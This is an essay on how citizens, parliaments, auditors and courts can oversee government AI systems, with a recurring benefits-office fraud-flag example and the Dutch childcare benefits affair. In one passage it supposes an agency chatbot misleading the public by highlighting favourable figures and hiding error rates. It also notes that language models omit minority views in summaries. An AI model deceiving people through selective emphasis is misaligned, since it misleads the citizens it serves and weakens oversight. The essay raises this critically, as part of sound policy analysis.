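Most governments publish a proposal and invite comments, but few people respond. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines how Australia, the United States and Colombia consulted the public about AI policy. Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. None of the three advertised its consultation widely, and their policies reflected little of what people wrote.

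A benefits office has an advantage over these governments because it knows who its system affects and has their addresses. It could invite a few hundred claimants, including people it wrongly flagged in a pilot, and pay them for their time.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members at random, usually so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Austria's climate assembly met over six weekends in 2022, and five online conversations fed into it, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026). An assembly would be a good way to decide how readily an AI system should flag claims as possible fraud, because few people can say offhand whether catching one more fraud is worth flagging 20 more honest claimants.

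An assembly of randomly chosen adults could easily leave out the people who know most. If one adult in ten claims a benefit, and a tenth of claimants have irregular earnings, an assembly of 100 adults will include about one claimant with irregular earnings. The office would need to consult these claimants separately and present what they say to the assembly.

In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell objects that such groups only provide information about what the public thinks. The public hasn't authorised the members to decide anything, and the members aren't accountable to the public afterwards. A government can ignore any conclusions it dislikes.

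Making the assembly's recommendations binding would give it power, but voters couldn't remove its members for setting a bad threshold. It seems better to leave the decision with the minister and require her to reply in public. Before the assembly meets, she could promise to answer each recommendation within 60 days, give reasons for any she rejects, and defend those reasons before a parliamentary committee.

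### vTaiwan

Taiwan has tried one process that officials could ignore and another that they had to respond to. vTaiwan grew out of the 2014 protest movement, when the government asked civic-minded programmers to build a way to consult the public. Its first test, in August 2015, was about how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*.

Its best-known tool is Polis, in which people write short statements and vote on one another's. Software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that several groups support. For example, Uber drivers and taxi drivers might disagree about licences but both want passengers to have insurance. People can't reply to each other directly, which makes quarrels less likely.

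"The Life of a Digital Democracy", from *Plurality*, a book co-written by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, reports that about 200,000 people were using vTaiwan when it was most popular. They discussed 28 issues in depth, and the government or legislature went on to legislate on 80% of them. The government had no duty to follow the results or even respond to them.

The 80% figure is also weaker evidence of citizens' influence than it seems. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, notes that vTaiwan took up an issue only once the government had agreed to it. Officials who had already decided to regulate Uber would probably have passed some law anyway. The process may well have improved that law, particularly since staff from the relevant agencies had to take part, but it gave citizens little power to raise a subject that ministers wanted to avoid.

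Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* cites harsher criticism from Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan. Hsu said that it hadn't been used for any major decision since 2018, and that legislators didn't take it seriously because they were free to ignore it. Volunteers kept running it, and in December 2024 they held a round on regulating AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted online and 44 came to a workshop in Taipei. The workshop participants were self-selected, so even unanimous agreement among them would have been weak evidence of what people in Taiwan wanted.

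Officials must respond to any proposal that gets enough support on Join, the government's own platform, though they can still refuse it. Plurality says that about half the population has used Join, and that it covers everyday matters such as when high schools should start in the morning. A benefits office could adopt the same rule for faults, so that if, say, 200 claimants reported the same problem, the director would have to investigate it and publish the findings.

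### Sorting thousands of replies

A successful consultation produces many responses that someone has to read. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Consult, a tool that British civil servants built on an OpenAI model, reads all the answers to a question, proposes a list of themes and assigns each answer to one or more of them.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. They work for the unit that built the tool. Six experts checked the themes that Consult had assigned, and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. Its average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1. This measure penalises a tool both for missing themes and for adding wrong ones. If a reviewer finds three themes in an answer and the tool finds two of them and nothing else,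 it has found two-thirds of the right themes, and everything it found was right. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of those two shares:

2 / (1 / (2/3) + 1 / 1) = 0.8.

People don't agree perfectly either. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time. The Scottish comparison probably overstates how closely Consult matches expert judgment, because the experts saw its answer before giving their own and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

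Consult was better at matching answers to its list of themes than at identifying answers the list didn't cover. The reviewers used the label "Other", for reasons that weren't on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so the tool had recorded some people who gave a reason as having given none. Consult had produced a longer list of themes before condensing it, and the reviewers later thought that the longer list would have covered most of these answers.

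Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than exact counts, and the rankings barely changed. On one question, Consult put the two most common themes in the wrong order, but no theme moved more than one place. On two other questions, however, a theme moved five places.

Ranking themes by how many people raise them is a reasonable guide to what most people care about, but a poor way to find faults. Suppose 5,000 people respond to the benefits office's proposal, and 25 of them explain that seasonal workers will be mistaken for fraudsters. That theme would rank near the bottom, although it accounts for 46% of the false fraud flags.

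Other research suggests that language models make this problem worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time. On both questions it examined in detail, every model represented minority views less well than other views. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that partisan bias in summaries of debates came mainly from leaving speakers out, and much less from misreporting them. An official who checks a summary only for false statements will miss these omissions.

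After the Scottish trial, the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they would still review the themes and the sorting. It then used the tool for a review of the water industry in England and Wales, which received more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. The experts can't have read every response in that time, which works out to about 1.6 seconds each.

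The accuracy figures from the water review are good. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. The government also says that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This second comparison favors Consult, because it had two chances to match and each group had only one. A third group that independently agreed with each of the others 55% of the time would match at least one of them about 80% of the time.

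The review team also read responses from "stakeholders" in detail. If these were mostly companies and organised groups, people read their answers closely, while most answers from ordinary households were only sorted into themes. An office with limited time could divide its attention more fairly by reading every answer the tool labels "Other" or "No Reason Given", plus a random sample of the rest. In the Scottish consultation, Consult used those labels 1,133 times. At 23 seconds each, checking them would have taken about seven hours.

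### The Habermas Machine

A more ambitious use of AI is to help people agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from a free exchange of reasons.

In a study of more than 5,000 people in Britain, small groups considered political questions, and each member privately wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the draft predicted to rank best overall, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to be closer afterwards.

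A preference of 56% is only modestly above chance, but a machine that merely equalled a human mediator would still be useful, since it could serve thousands of groups at once. Whether the groups deliberated is less clear, because members sent their opinions and criticisms to the machine and never had to answer each other's arguments. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* doesn't discuss this experiment, but warns that tools which draft consensus statements may oversimplify a debate and propose "central options" that hide its complexity. On the fraud threshold, for example, a group might endorse "the office should fight fraud while treating honest people fairly", which wouldn't help the minister choose between 49,500 false flags and 9,900.

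Farrell's objection to assemblies applies here too, since the groups had no authority and nobody had to act on their statements. The system also predicts how people will rank a statement, so a government might be tempted to stop asking them. The OECD says that governments shouldn't use simulated citizens in place of real ones. A simulation can only reproduce views that resemble its data, and the office consults claimants partly to learn what its data don't contain. Most uses of AI in public participation are still experimental. Of the 50 that the OECD studied, 32 were pilots or one-off projects.

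### Accepting a system and controlling it

Before adopting an AI system, a government can use surveys to learn how much power people want AI to have. *How Do Citizens Perceive the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector Decisions?* (Haesevoets et al., 2024) reports three studies with British respondents. They wanted AI to have some weight in public decisions, but considerably less than human decision-makers, and they preferred it to advise those people rather than decide by itself.

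However, people may approve of a process they can't influence. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked people about AI in taxation, welfare and policing, and varied the descriptions they gave. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in the institution but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that brought out the risks, such as decisions that are hard to understand, challenge or reverse, sharply lowered both.

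People can also feel in control when they aren't. Sele and Chugunova's participants preferred an algorithm they could adjust, and claimants might similarly prefer a fraud-flagging system that came with an online feedback form, even if nobody read the feedback.

An approval rating can't replace a right to object. If 70% of claimants say they trust the system that flags their claims, the office has learned something about its reputation, but the survey gives the other 30% no way to change the threshold. Citizens can also control a system they dislike if the minister would have to withdraw it after losing a vote in parliament. The office should ask in its surveys whether people approve of the system and, separately, whether they know how to get it changed. It should then check whether those who say they know how are right.

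### When writing to the government becomes cheap

Chatbots have made it much easier to get a government's attention. They can explain a rule in plain language, check whether someone qualifies and write a competent objection. With their help, a cleaner who writes poor German may now send a letter as clear as a lawyer's. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises Serge Sharoff's argument that public debate favours people who already know the right vocabulary, and that AI can help others turn their experience into arguments that officials recognise.

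The offices that receive these letters may struggle to keep up. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use "agentic flooding" to describe cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests, and the surge substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, and in nearly all their cases people have a chatbot write the text and then submit it themselves.

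A search across 12 countries found 84 possible cases, in 11 of them, of AI changing demand for a service. A language model suggested 2,288 services that might be affected and looked for evidence on nearly all of them, and a person reviewed the results. A service was included if AI could plausibly make requests easier to make, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Officials did so in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

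The study therefore records who blamed AI, and doesn't measure how much of any surge AI caused, as Schmitz and colleagues openly acknowledge. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They argue that if AI weren't the cause, many officials in different countries must have independently made the same mistake. This is a fair point, but the officials may not be independent, since they read similar news, and officials with a backlog would rather blame chatbots than their own staffing. On the other hand, the method misses every surge that nobody has publicly linked to AI.

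The strain from AI has mostly been moderate so far, with some striking exceptions. Claims in some German social courts rose by 55% in 2025, which the courts largely attribute to AI, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Some of this added demand comes from people getting services and benefits they were already entitled to. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, presumably because many potholes had gone unreported. Britain's benefits ministry bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, so it would need more money if everyone who was entitled applied. A government that has relied on complicated forms to keep its spending down will see it as a crisis when applying becomes easier.

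The administrative cost may be smaller than officials fear. If chatbots helped another 100,000 people a year to claim from the benefits office, and the fraud rate stayed the same, the system would raise 5,850 more flags. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1.3 more officials. The benefits themselves would cost far more, but parliament should decide whether to pay them, and the office shouldn't discourage claims by making the form harder to complete.

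### Who pays when the government adds obstacles

Fees, compulsory appointments and closed websites are the quickest ways to reduce demand. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments responded by making requests harder to submit. Australia considered reintroducing fees for requests to see government documents, and Japan blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work in most cases, but warn that they keep out poorer people, people less comfortable with computers and others who are already vulnerable.

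A €30 fee to challenge a refusal would be a twentieth of a €600 monthly benefit, and the claimant would have to pay it just after the office had stopped her money. A company that files thousands of claims and expects €300 from each one it wins would treat the fee as a business expense. The fee would deter the person with one good case, while much of the mass filing would continue. Requiring an in-person appointment would stop the company's software, but also a claimant who uses a wheelchair or can't take a morning off work.

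Other measures are fairer but take longer. A structured form with a word limit would deal with the 4,000-page letter. The office could also fill in details it already has, so that claimants don't need a chatbot or a lawyer. And it could limit each person to one open claim for the same benefit, which hardly affects honest people. In 21 cases, governments introduced AI tools to process the extra requests. That may be sensible for sorting letters, but letting software refuse claims would undo the improvement in access.

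### Official propaganda and manufactured comments

Caputo would have agencies use AI to help people comment on proposed rules. A chatbot would explain the proposal, with links to the underlying documents, and then help people describe how it affects them and what evidence they have. Software would group the comments by issue, and the agency would answer each group. He would keep an ordinary text box for anyone who doesn't want help.

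Caputo sees an obvious danger in letting an agency run the chatbot that explains its own plans. Without lying, the benefits office's chatbot could mislead people by telling everyone that the system catches 90% of fraud and mentioning only when asked that 85 in every 100 flags are wrong. Caputo would require agencies by law to present credible alternatives and the best arguments for them. An outside body would check samples of the chatbot's answers, and people could sue to overturn a decision if the explanations had been unbalanced. The outside body could start by asking the chatbot for the strongest case against the fraud flag and comparing its answer with the impact assessment.

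The other danger is that people outside the agency can use AI to generate comments that imitate public opinion. American agencies already receive large numbers of these. Suppose 2,000 real people respond to the office's consultation, and 1,200 of them want the higher threshold, which flags fewer honest claimants. If someone who prefers the lower threshold generates 1,000 more comments, the 60% majority for the higher threshold becomes a 60% majority for the lower one, by 1,800 comments to 1,200.

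Caputo suggests checking that each comment comes from a real person, and using hidden markers or detection software to identify AI-written text. He admits that the detection methods are immature. They would also flag the comment from the cleaner who used a chatbot, even though it expresses a real person's objection. If the office gave AI-written comments less weight, it would penalise the people these tools help most.

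One proposal is to count duplicate public comments as a sign of how many people care about an issue, but not as separate pieces of evidence. Not counting copies as extra evidence is a good defence against mass commenting, because a government office then has to answer each argument only once, no matter who wrote it or how many copies it receives. Using the number of comments to measure public concern is vulnerable, since a campaign that varies the wording of its comments can still make an opinion look popular.

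### What identity checks cost

Checking identities would remove most of the 1,000 invented people, but it wouldn't stop a company from paying real people to use their names. Schmitz and colleagues also favour digital identity, because it lets an office limit requests per person and fill in forms automatically. More than 100 jurisdictions have a digital identity system, but the quality of these systems varies greatly.

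The check itself can distort the result. A claimant may not want to criticise the fraud flag under her own name to the office that pays her rent money. Others have no smartphone or valid passport. If 300 of the 1,200 people who wanted the higher threshold dropped out for such reasons, their majority would shrink from 60% to 53% without anyone knowing why.

The office can reduce the loss of privacy by having a separate body check identities. That body would confirm only that a comment came from a real resident who hadn't already commented. It would never see the comment, and the office would never see the name. People without digital identification could get a single-use code at a library or by post. This makes the process slower and more expensive, and claimants would have to trust that the two bodies kept their records apart.

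The office can often avoid the check by collecting arguments and measuring opinion separately. It can accept anonymous comments in an open consultation if officials treat them only as arguments and never count them. To find out how many people hold a view, it can write to a random sample of claimants and of the wider public. Nobody can add invented people to a sample that the office has drawn itself. With 1,000 replies, the office could measure support for a threshold to within about three percentage points, provided that those who replied were similar to those who didn't.

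## Opening the systems to parliament, auditors and courts

Members of parliament, auditors and judges are supposed to check the benefits office's work, but like claimants, they can't object to a fraud flag unless they know it exists. Many governments therefore publish a register of the AI systems they use.

### What registers show and what they leave out

The American inventory, updated by OMB in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI, including the 445 high-impact ones, but not all of them are in operation. The total includes planned uses (Sanders and Schneier, *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, 2026). Most entries are pilots or systems that agencies haven't started using, and agencies have already retired about 9%, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The list also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.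 Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can certify common commercial products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. A commercial chatbot that caseworkers use to draft refusal letters could therefore be missing from the list if their agency decides that this use isn't high-impact.

The inventory is a poor measure of growth, too. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%, because they start from different totals for 2024. Over a quarter of the rise Brookings measured comes from NASA, whose count went from 18 uses to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported without greatly changing its use of AI.

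The high-impact label matters more than the total because it triggers the safeguards in M-25-21. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency said this was because the system wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden-era rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

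The two tests could give different results for the benefits office. With 13 reviewers, the office clears 51% of flags, so an official could argue that the flag isn't the principal basis for a refusal. But the office never refuses anyone for fraud without a flag, so the system would clearly be high-impact under Friedler's test.

Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lack some of the risk information that OMB requires. A blank field may mean that an agency skipped a test or only that it didn't report one, and outsiders can't tell which. Researchers could count the blanks only because the government publishes a list of its systems. In the same list, FedScoop found two tools that a health department agency uses to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Members of Congress who object to that use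 can now question the agency about it.

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 federal bodies. The researchers counted the answers in fixed fields, such as who uses a system and who built it, and coded the written descriptions for what these revealed about data, uncertainty, staff training, law and officials' discretion. One researcher did the first round of coding and the others discussed it, but they didn't calculate how often they agreed, so the counts are firmer evidence than the interpretation. The study covered only the register entries, so it doesn't show how well the systems work.

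They found that 86.3% of the systems are for government employees, but such systems can still affect the public. The benefits office's fraud flag would fall into this group, since its users are officials. So does Fuzzy Search, a Canadian border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register, but its entry barely mentions how officers check its flags. Almost a quarter of all entries don't specify the system's data, and few describe how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes.

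Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process visa applications, doesn't appear under that name, so an applicant's lawyer who searches for "Chinook" finds nothing. Das and colleagues don't know whether the government left it out or listed it under another name.

Britain's register of government AI tools had 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Murray, a minister, told parliament in *Government Departments* (2026) that the register covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Murray said in another answer that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use. The share of tools that the 125 records represent is therefore unknown. The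 government has met its target of publishing a record for every tool in scope that its departments had identified by March 2025, but the target doesn't cover tools that no department identified.

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in the central government and found only about 5% of them in the national register. The Dutch government (2025) then said it was exploring whether to make registration compulsory. Parliament had passed or debated several motions about the slow progress, and the government reported that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

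Some governments publish individual statements instead, which help only if people can find them. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their AI use since February 2025. Many are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### An entry that someone can use

The benefits office could describe its fraud flag as "a machine-learning tool that helps staff prioritise claims for review", and say that employees use it and that it speeds up fraud detection. This description would be accurate but of no use to a claimant.

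A useful entry would name the law that permits the flag, the minister who set the threshold and the date she set it. It would explain what happens to a flagged claim and give last year's figures: reviewers checked 58,500 flags, cleared 29,700 and upheld 28,800, and every upheld flag led to a refusal. It would give the false-flag rate, which is 5% for all honest claimants and 23% for those with irregular earnings. It would also list every name the tool goes by, the current version, a link to the impact assessment, and the team that answers questions and takes complaints.

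With those figures, a lawyer could ask why one group's rate is so much higher, and an auditor would know to check the refusals. The office should update the figures every year, because an entry that describes the system only as it was at launch can't show that it has since got worse.

Even a fairly detailed register entry can leave out hazards. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined a Dutch city's entry for Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The entry covered the data, the legal articles, the caseworkers' role and the complaints procedure. The researchers mapped the system with eight people from the city, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen's offices. Together they identified hazards that the register alone wouldn't have revealed, including declining performance and people's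 inability to contest wrong decisions. Eight participants can't show how often these problems occur, but ombudsmen hear from people whom a system has failed, so a city would do well to ask them before it publishes an entry.

De Troya and colleagues also cite Rotterdam's court of auditors, which found in 2024 that it wasn't clear whom the city's register was meant to inform. One proposal is to write registers mainly for watchdogs and oversight bodies. That seems right for error rates, as long as claimants still get a letter about their own cases. The same paper cites evidence that keeping a register makes an organisation more disciplined, because staff have to list their systems and check the risks. This partly answers the worry of Das and colleagues that registers give the appearance of accountability without a way to contest anything.

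### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A complete register entry would still have left out much of what went wrong in the Netherlands. Dutch parents pay for childcare and receive an advance from the state towards the cost. After the year ends, officials work out how much the parents were entitled to. For years the tax authority, which then ran the scheme, interpreted the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the fees lost the whole year's benefit. If she had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200, she could have to repay all of it.

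A risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority didn't need that information to assess the risk, and the regulator called its use discriminatory. In 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

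The model selected files, but officials stopped the payments and demanded the money back. When they suspected a childminding agency, they sometimes cut off the parents who used it without first establishing that each parent had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman investigated one such case, involving 232 families, and called for compensation in 2017. Officials also classified many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans.

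Sorota describes automated systems that tracked benefits with minimal human intervention, which puts too much of the blame on the software. Even a fair model would have selected parents for a process that could take €10,000 from them over a €200 gap. Under a proportionate rule, the discriminatory model would still have been unlawful, but far fewer of the parents it selected would have faced ruin.

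Parliament was slow partly because it had helped to create the problem. It had passed the law, and many members wanted tougher action on fraud after news reports in 2013 about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits. A few members, notably Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, later asked about the parents, but ministers gave late or incomplete answers. A legal adviser at the tax authority had written in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly in the case the ombudsman was investigating and should compensate the parents, but parliament didn't get her memo until 2020.

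The courts were slow too. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Parliament hadn't rewritten the rule before then, so the court could probably have changed its reading earlier. In its own review two years later, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, the administrative courts and parliament itself. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each and resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and led the following government. *Blind to People and the Law*, the 2024 report of a second inquiry, again blamed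 all three branches of the state.

If the tax authority had published the model's inputs in 2016, someone might have noticed the nationality indicator. The all-or-nothing rule, however, wasn't part of the model, and courts were already applying it in public. The branch of the finance ministry that now pays childcare benefit planned to register its algorithms only in 2026, a year later than the tax authority. The Dutch government reported that the tax authority had 84 algorithms to consider and had covered 39 of them in 35 published entries.

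### What parliament can do

Parliament can refuse to authorise a system in law, or authorise it with conditions. For the benefits office, it could limit the use of an upheld flag to starting an investigation, and ban nationality as an input. The Dutch case suggests also adding a clause that lets officials and judges depart from a rule when its result would be plainly disproportionate, as the Dutch parliament did in its benefits law in 2020.

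Control of the budget is useful because a project can't start without money. Britain's register is government policy and has no statutory basis. According to Murray, the government enforces it partly by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before it approves spending on a tool the register covers. Teams can easily forget that commitment after launch, so parliament could withhold the last payment until the record is published.

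A bad AI system keeps running until a majority in parliament acts against it, unless the law that permits it has an expiry date. If a law that lets a system flag possible fraud expires after three years, the system has to stop unless a majority votes to renew the law. Members could still renew it without reading anything, so the law should require an outside audit six months before the vote.

Members can also question ministers. In January 2026 a British member asked how many AI tools the government was using and what level of human oversight applied to decisions made with them. Murray answered the oversight question by saying that all projects had access to the government's guidance and expertise. The member could not learn from this what officials actually do. A question that calls for a number, such as how many flags officials rejected last month, is harder to answer with a general statement.

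Committees have more time than individual members to follow up. The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee published a report on the use of AI in government in March 2025. In July 2026, the top official at DSIT, the science ministry, was still updating the committee on one of its recommendations, in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). Ministers have less reason to hope that a committee will lose interest if it asks for such letters.

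Caputo thinks the US Congress has too few staff to oversee federal agencies, and proposes giving them an AI tool for querying the records behind a rule. A staff member could ask which assumption drives a cost estimate and how a different assumption would change the conclusion. He would have Congress's support agencies develop the tool, and he concedes that it can't help legislators who don't want to do oversight. The tool also can't find what an agency has left out of the record, so it would not have given Dutch members of parliament the legal adviser's memo.

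### What an audit can find

An audit office with proper powers can demand documents and data, interview staff and run its own tests on an AI system. It usually can't order changes, so it depends on parliament to act on what it finds.

Testing can be very simple. In a 2025 audit of the Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres, Canada's auditor general asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions, and it answered two correctly. That result is a good reason to investigate further, but six questions are too few to measure the chatbot's accuracy well. A chatbot that answers 60% of such questions correctly would still get two or fewer out of six right about 18% of the time.

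For the benefits office, auditors need to examine more cases and choose them from the right group. Suppose they examine its decisions before any appeals. With its 13 reviewers, the office refuses 28,800 claims a year, including 19,800 honest ones, and pays 1,000 fraudulent claims that the system missed. So 20,800 of its million decisions are wrong, or about 2%.

The director could therefore tell parliament that 98% of decisions are right, and a random sample of 400 decisions would support her, because only about eight would be wrong. But the sample would include only 11 or 12 refusals, too few to estimate the error rate among refusals with much precision.

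If the auditors instead draw 400 cases from the 28,800 adverse decisions, they will find about 275 wrong ones, or 69%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 400) ≈ 0.045,

so the sample will usually be within about 5 percentage points of the true figure. Even at the bottom of that range, most refusals are wrong. A much larger office wouldn't need a larger sample, because the margin depends almost entirely on the number of cases examined. At an hour per case, the work would take about a quarter of one official's year and cost roughly €16,000.

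Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 2% covers the office's whole workload, nearly all of which is paying honest people, while the 69% covers only the people it refuses. An office could lower the first figure by processing more easy claims, without helping anyone it refuses.

The auditors should draw the sample themselves from payment records and case logs, because a list from the office might omit claims that an AI agent closed without formally refusing them. They also have to investigate each case afresh by checking payroll records and talking to the claimant. If they read only the office's file, they will see the same flag and signature that the reviewer saw. They should also record who the wrongly refused people are. If reviewers clear wrong flags at the same rate for everyone, about 125 of the 275 will have irregular earnings.

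Caputo suggests that AI could eventually check every decision instead of a sample, since running another copy of a model is cheap and most decisions now get no outside review. This could help the auditors find suspicious refusals. But an auditing model may miss the same problems as the model it audits, so people would still have to check a random sample of the cases it passed.

### What courts can do

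A court can overturn one decision, suspend a system while a case continues, or annul the rule behind it. The judge in Arkansas who stopped the state from cutting seven people's home care used the second power. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. The state hadn't disclosed how the risk model worked, but the court didn't need to understand the model to rule that the legislation was too opaque and had too few safeguards to justify the intrusion into people's private lives.

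Caputo warns that if a court annuls every decision in which a faulty system was used, millions of people might have to wait for an overloaded agency to decide their cases again, including many whom the fault never affected. He thinks it may often be better to send the matter back to the agency and let its decisions stand in the meantime, but that annulment may be necessary if the system has systematically refused benefits to people who were entitled to them. A court can also issue an injunction aimed at one fault or order an outside audit.

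In the benefits office, a court could annul the 28,800 refusals and leave the approvals in place. If it also ordered the office to pay the refused applicants €600 a month during a new two-month investigation, fraudulent claimants would receive about €10.8 million. Honest ones would receive about €23.8 million that the office already owed them. Because 69% of the refusals were wrong, leaving them in place during the new investigation would be hard to justify.

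### The trap between capability and accountability

Judges are often reluctant to examine technical decisions. In a dispute about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo quotes him to illustrate what he calls the "capability-accountability trap": governments need expert staff to handle complicated problems such as railways and pollution, but the more expert those staff become, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to follow what they do.

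American law responded by requiring agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Judges who couldn't tell whether an answer was right could at least check how the agency had reached it. These requirements then piled up. Caputo's example is a recent revision of an air-quality limit, which changed one number, took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. The explanation alone ran to 200 pages, so few people could follow a procedure that was supposed to make government easier to check.

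Caputo believes that the Supreme Court is trying to escape the trap by moving power to institutions it finds easier to understand. In 2024 it stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo accepts that accountability has eroded but thinks this remedy sacrifices expertise the government needs. The remedy also solves only part of the problem, because voters may know that the president is responsible for an agency without knowing why its software flagged them.

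The Dutch affair is a problem for his theory because the courts enforced the all-or-nothing rule even though it was simple enough for any judge to understand. Making a system easier to understand removes one excuse for weak oversight, but it doesn't make overseers willing to act.

### Deference to audit, and the risk of checking paperwork

Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would presume that the technical part of a decision is reasonable if the system has passed independent checks. Judges would rely on those checks instead of evaluating the algorithm themselves or trusting the agency because it is expert. Claimants would have to point to a specific flaw, not just assert that AI is untrustworthy.

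He prefers this to making agencies explain each decision in familiar legal terms, because an agency can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match what the system did. His audit regime has three layers. Audit units inside agencies would do the routine work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, would check those units, as would inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within the executive branch. A central body would review the systems with the greatest impact.

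Some of these auditors are more independent than others. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and a central reviewer in the White House budget office would answer to the same president as the agencies it reviewed. GAO is better placed to give the independent confirmation, although Caputo says it would need more technical staff.

Judges might end up only checking paperwork. Caputo partly accepts this concern, saying that courts can verify that documents exist but not that they are accurate. Suppose a benefits office has a complete dossier, a signed impact assessment and trained reviewers, and gives a reason and a signature for every refusal. An auditor who checks 400 refusals for the right documents will find every file complete, even if investigating the cases again would show that 275 of the refusals were wrong. If the law accepts the document check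 as an audit, courts that defer to audits would protect the office from challenges by the people it wrongly refused.

The second kind is more useful to a judge than paperwork, because she can understand that 275 of 400 people should have received their money without knowing how the model works. An agency can't answer the case of a claimant it refused by citing the 98% figure. The presumption in the agency's favour should therefore depend on a recent outside audit of adverse decisions, and it should lapse if the error rate exceeds a limit set by parliament, such as 10%. Before relying on an audit, the judge should ask who drew the sample, which decisions it came from and how the auditors established the right answer.

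Even a good audit can miss an unjust rule, because auditors check a refusal against the law as officials and courts interpret it. In the Netherlands before October 2019, they would have marked a demand for €10,000 over a missing €200 as correct. Caputo's presumption covers only the technical part of a decision, so judges would still have to decide for themselves what the law requires and whether its effect on the claimant is proportionate.

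## Keeping the people and skills to govern without the system

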